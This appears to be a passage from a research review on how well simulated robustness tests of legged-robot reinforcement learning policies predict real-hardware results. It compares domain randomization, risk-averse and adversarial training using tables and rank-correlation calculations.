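In simulation, pacing was clearly more robust than trotting. It carried twice as much extra mass, handled steeper slopes and worked with weaker motor responses. On the real robot, trotting did at least as well as pacing in every test. The experiment used one policy per gait, so the difference could be due to chance, and it compared gaits rather than training methods. Still, it shows that a large lead in simulation can disappear on hardware.

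Randomizing mass, inertia, motor gain and delay together lowered the robot's top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and in reality. Randomizing only the delay, by up to 20 milliseconds, was more useful. It raised the longest delay the robot could tolerate from about 17 to 32 milliseconds, again both in simulation and in reality.

Other design choices mattered more than randomization. The policy failed on the real robot if the researchers withheld the body's velocity from it or made the motors respond more stiffly, and randomization did not fix either problem. The table gives the simulated limits for each version:

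| Version | Extra mass | Delay | Sideways push | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, default design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | Works |
| Pace, no velocity | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | Fails |
| Pace, no velocity, randomized | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | Fails |
| Trot, default design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | Works |
| Trot, stiff motors | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | Fails |
| Trot, stiff motors, randomized | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | Fails |

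The two versions that tolerated the longest delays in simulation both failed on the real robot. Among the simulated tests, only the sideways push separated the versions that worked from the ones that failed. This could easily be luck rather than a sign that pushes predict transfer. Xie and colleagues ran five tests on all six versions. If the tests were unrelated to transfer and to each other, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one separated the two groups perfectly.

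*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) also found that a policy trained without randomization performed well, in walking tests at a facility that imitates the Moon's surface. A policy trained on gradually steeper slopes did well too, but the robot fell in some trials with a policy trained on varied friction.

### Demonstrations of a single method

Many physical trials show that a method can work, but not that it beats another. In *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), for example, policies trained with domain randomization let a real Unitree Go1 walk, stand on two legs and recover from falls without further training.

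Much of the physical evidence for risk-averse training comes from papers that compare methods in simulation and then demonstrate their own on a robot. *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this with an ANYmal robot, whose operator can adjust how risk-averse the policy is. A risk-averse setting is safer for walking down stairs, but with it the robot does not climb a dangerous obstacle that it can get over with a risk-seeking setting. Risk-averse training can also be combined with randomization. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) trains for CVaR in randomized simulators.

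Some researchers use the robot itself to choose or improve the policy. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) use CVaR to train a family of policies with different levels of risk aversion. A simple trial-and-error algorithm then tries them on the terrain the robot has to cross and settles on the best one within two minutes. This removes the need to trust a simulated ranking, provided that the robot can safely try the bad policies. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) adapts the policy itself in a model of the dynamics learned from the real world. Its two-legged robot carried a payload equal to 80% of its own weight and walked on oiled ground.

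### Measuring agreement with rank correlation

Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. For n methods without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. It equals 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The GRAM experiments provide a small example. The table compares simulated scores inside the training range with walking times on the real robot under default conditions:

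| Method | Simulated score | Rank | Real time | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher–student | 0.94 | 1 | 8.62 s | 3 | 4 |
| GRAM | 0.92 | 2 | 7.95 s | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial | 0.87 | 3 | 8.07 s | 2 | 1 |

The squared rank differences sum to 6, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. In the hardest conditions, adversarial training scored 0.59 in simulation and succeeded 12 times on the real robot, GRAM scored 0.58 and succeeded 15 times, and the teacher–student method scored 0.42 and succeeded twice. Only the top two methods swap places, so ρ is 0.5.

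Neither figure means much, because with three methods a random order gives a correlation of 0.5 or more half the time. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences. In the hardest conditions, the teacher–student method was far behind both in simulation and on the robot, and the methods that swapped places had almost equal simulated scores. The tests also measured slightly different things, since the simulated score rewards following commands in many directions, while the real robot only walked straight ahead.

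The same calculation for the Furuta pendulum, with mean reward as the physical score, gives 0 for the grid of motor resistance and gravity and −0.2 for the grid of masses. These figures are poor, but they come from only four methods, with one handpicked policy for each.

None of these trials compares domain randomization, adversarial training and risk-averse training on the same robot, so they can't show how well simulation ranks the three families. A useful study would need many more methods, or many versions of each, with several training runs for every one. Even with ten methods, the correlation between simulated and physical results would have to exceed about 0.65 to make chance an unlikely explanation. In the earlier trial on the Unitree A1, the robot walked better with domain randomization than with a method that used an uncertainty penalty. Adding that trial doesn't solve the problem,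 because each trial used a different robot, task and score.

### Are simulated suites still worth using?

The best argument for simulated suites is the amount of testing they allow. In RRLS, testing one method on one robot takes 50,000 episodes, with five at each of 1,000 settings for each of ten training runs. If each episode took 20 seconds, a real robot would have to run continuously for more than 11 days, not counting falls, repairs or the time needed to change its mass. Queeney and colleagues ran 105 trials, which is a lot for a physical comparison but only five per method in each condition.

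Simulations are also repeatable. Muratore and colleagues tested every policy from the same starting states in simulation. On the real cart-pole, a separate controller first had to swing the pole up, so each trial began slightly differently and the returns varied more.

Some tests are practical only in simulation. Xie and colleagues could run their sideways-push test precisely only in the simulator because they had no equipment for applying a measured push to their robot. Searching for the point at which a robot falls is also much cheaper in simulation.

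The main objection is that the choice of grid is arbitrary, and in the pendulum tests that choice affected which method led. Active randomization led on two of the three grids and ARPL on the other, but uniform randomization did best on the real pendulum. Testing on a larger grid of the same parameters would give more precise scores, but it would not make those parameters more relevant to the real pendulum.

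Measurements of the robot can make the choice less arbitrary. The manufacturer's figure for the Laikago's body mass is usually within 5% of the true value, and the robot's delay is usually under 4 milliseconds. A test with 20 kg of extra mass or a 40-millisecond delay is useful if the robot will carry heavy loads or run on slower hardware. Otherwise, it rewards robustness that the robot doesn't need and that may slow it down. For the Laikago, a test of foot contact or of errors in the estimated velocity would be closer to the problems that made policies fail.
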